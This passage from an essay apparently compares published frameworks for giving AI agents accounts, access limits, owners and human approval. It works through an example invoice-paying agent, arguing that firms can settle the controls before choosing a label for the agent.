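| Scott (employee) | A human manager | Yes, a service account | Temporary access for each job | Every action for 30 days, then a sample | Access expires after each job |
| PECB (contractor) | A named person | Not spelled out | The minimum, with an expiry date | A person approves actions with serious consequences | A kill switch and regular tests of it |
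| Okta (new category) | The user who starts the session, and the team that owns the agent | Yes, alongside the user's | Access for one session | Recording, and rules that block forbidden commands | Access ends with the session or when the firm removes the agent |

Scott tells firms to treat an agent like a teammate and give it a service account. Okta says an agent is not a service account but recommends very similar temporary access, so an administrator could produce nearly the same settings by following either. The two seem to disagree mostly about words when it comes to separate identity and least privilege. Wiles and colleagues' advice is about managers and doesn't specify what kind of account an agent should have, so a firm could combine it with any of the other recommendations.

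They differ more over whether an agent should gain authority as it proves itself. Telang and colleagues would let a reliable agent act alone within limits. Spinellis would not delegate final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions, since a good record does not make a bad payment recoverable. An employee-style policy might eventually let the invoice agent pay bills under $500 by itself, but under a policy based on Spinellis's advice, the firm would first check whether it could get the money back.

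The two designs also differ in whether an agent can work when nobody is there, whatever the firm calls it. In Okta's demonstration, the agent gets access only because a person has just logged in. An invoice agent running at 3 a.m. would have no logged-in user, so the firm would have to give it some authority of its own or make it wait until morning. Scott's design doesn't require a person to log in, because the agent can request a temporary token for each job under its own identity.

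The supporters also disagree about who should answer for a mistake. Wiles would choose one permanent owner, while Okta's log records the user who started each session. If the finance manager owns the invoice agent and a clerk asks it to change a supplier's bank details, the firm needs a rule for dividing responsibility between them. Under Mayer Brown's contract, the agent's supplier might also pay for some losses, but the manager would still have a duty to check.

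Ferrazzi and Smith say that no agent belongs permanently in one category. They describe five ways of seeing an agent (tool, intern, service provider, teammate and expert) and would choose among them according to the task, the risk and the agent's record. This is sensible advice for supervisors, but seeing an agent differently does not change what its account can access. Suppose the invoice agent acts as an "expert" in the morning, when it only reads spending data, and as a "service provider" in the afternoon, when it schedules payments. Unless its access changes with the task, it can also schedule payments in the morning.

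An organisation can therefore settle most of the controls before it chooses a name. For the invoice agent, a firm might create a separate account that can read invoices and purchase orders and draft payments but not release them. The account would expire every three months unless its owner renewed it, and the firm would set out in writing which drafts a person must read in full. "Tool" seems the safest word to show the person who approves the payments, since the limited evidence of harm concerns "employee" and the approver needs to know that the decision is theirs. A line above the approval button could make this clearer than any of the four categories: "Software prepared this payment. You are responsible for approving it."
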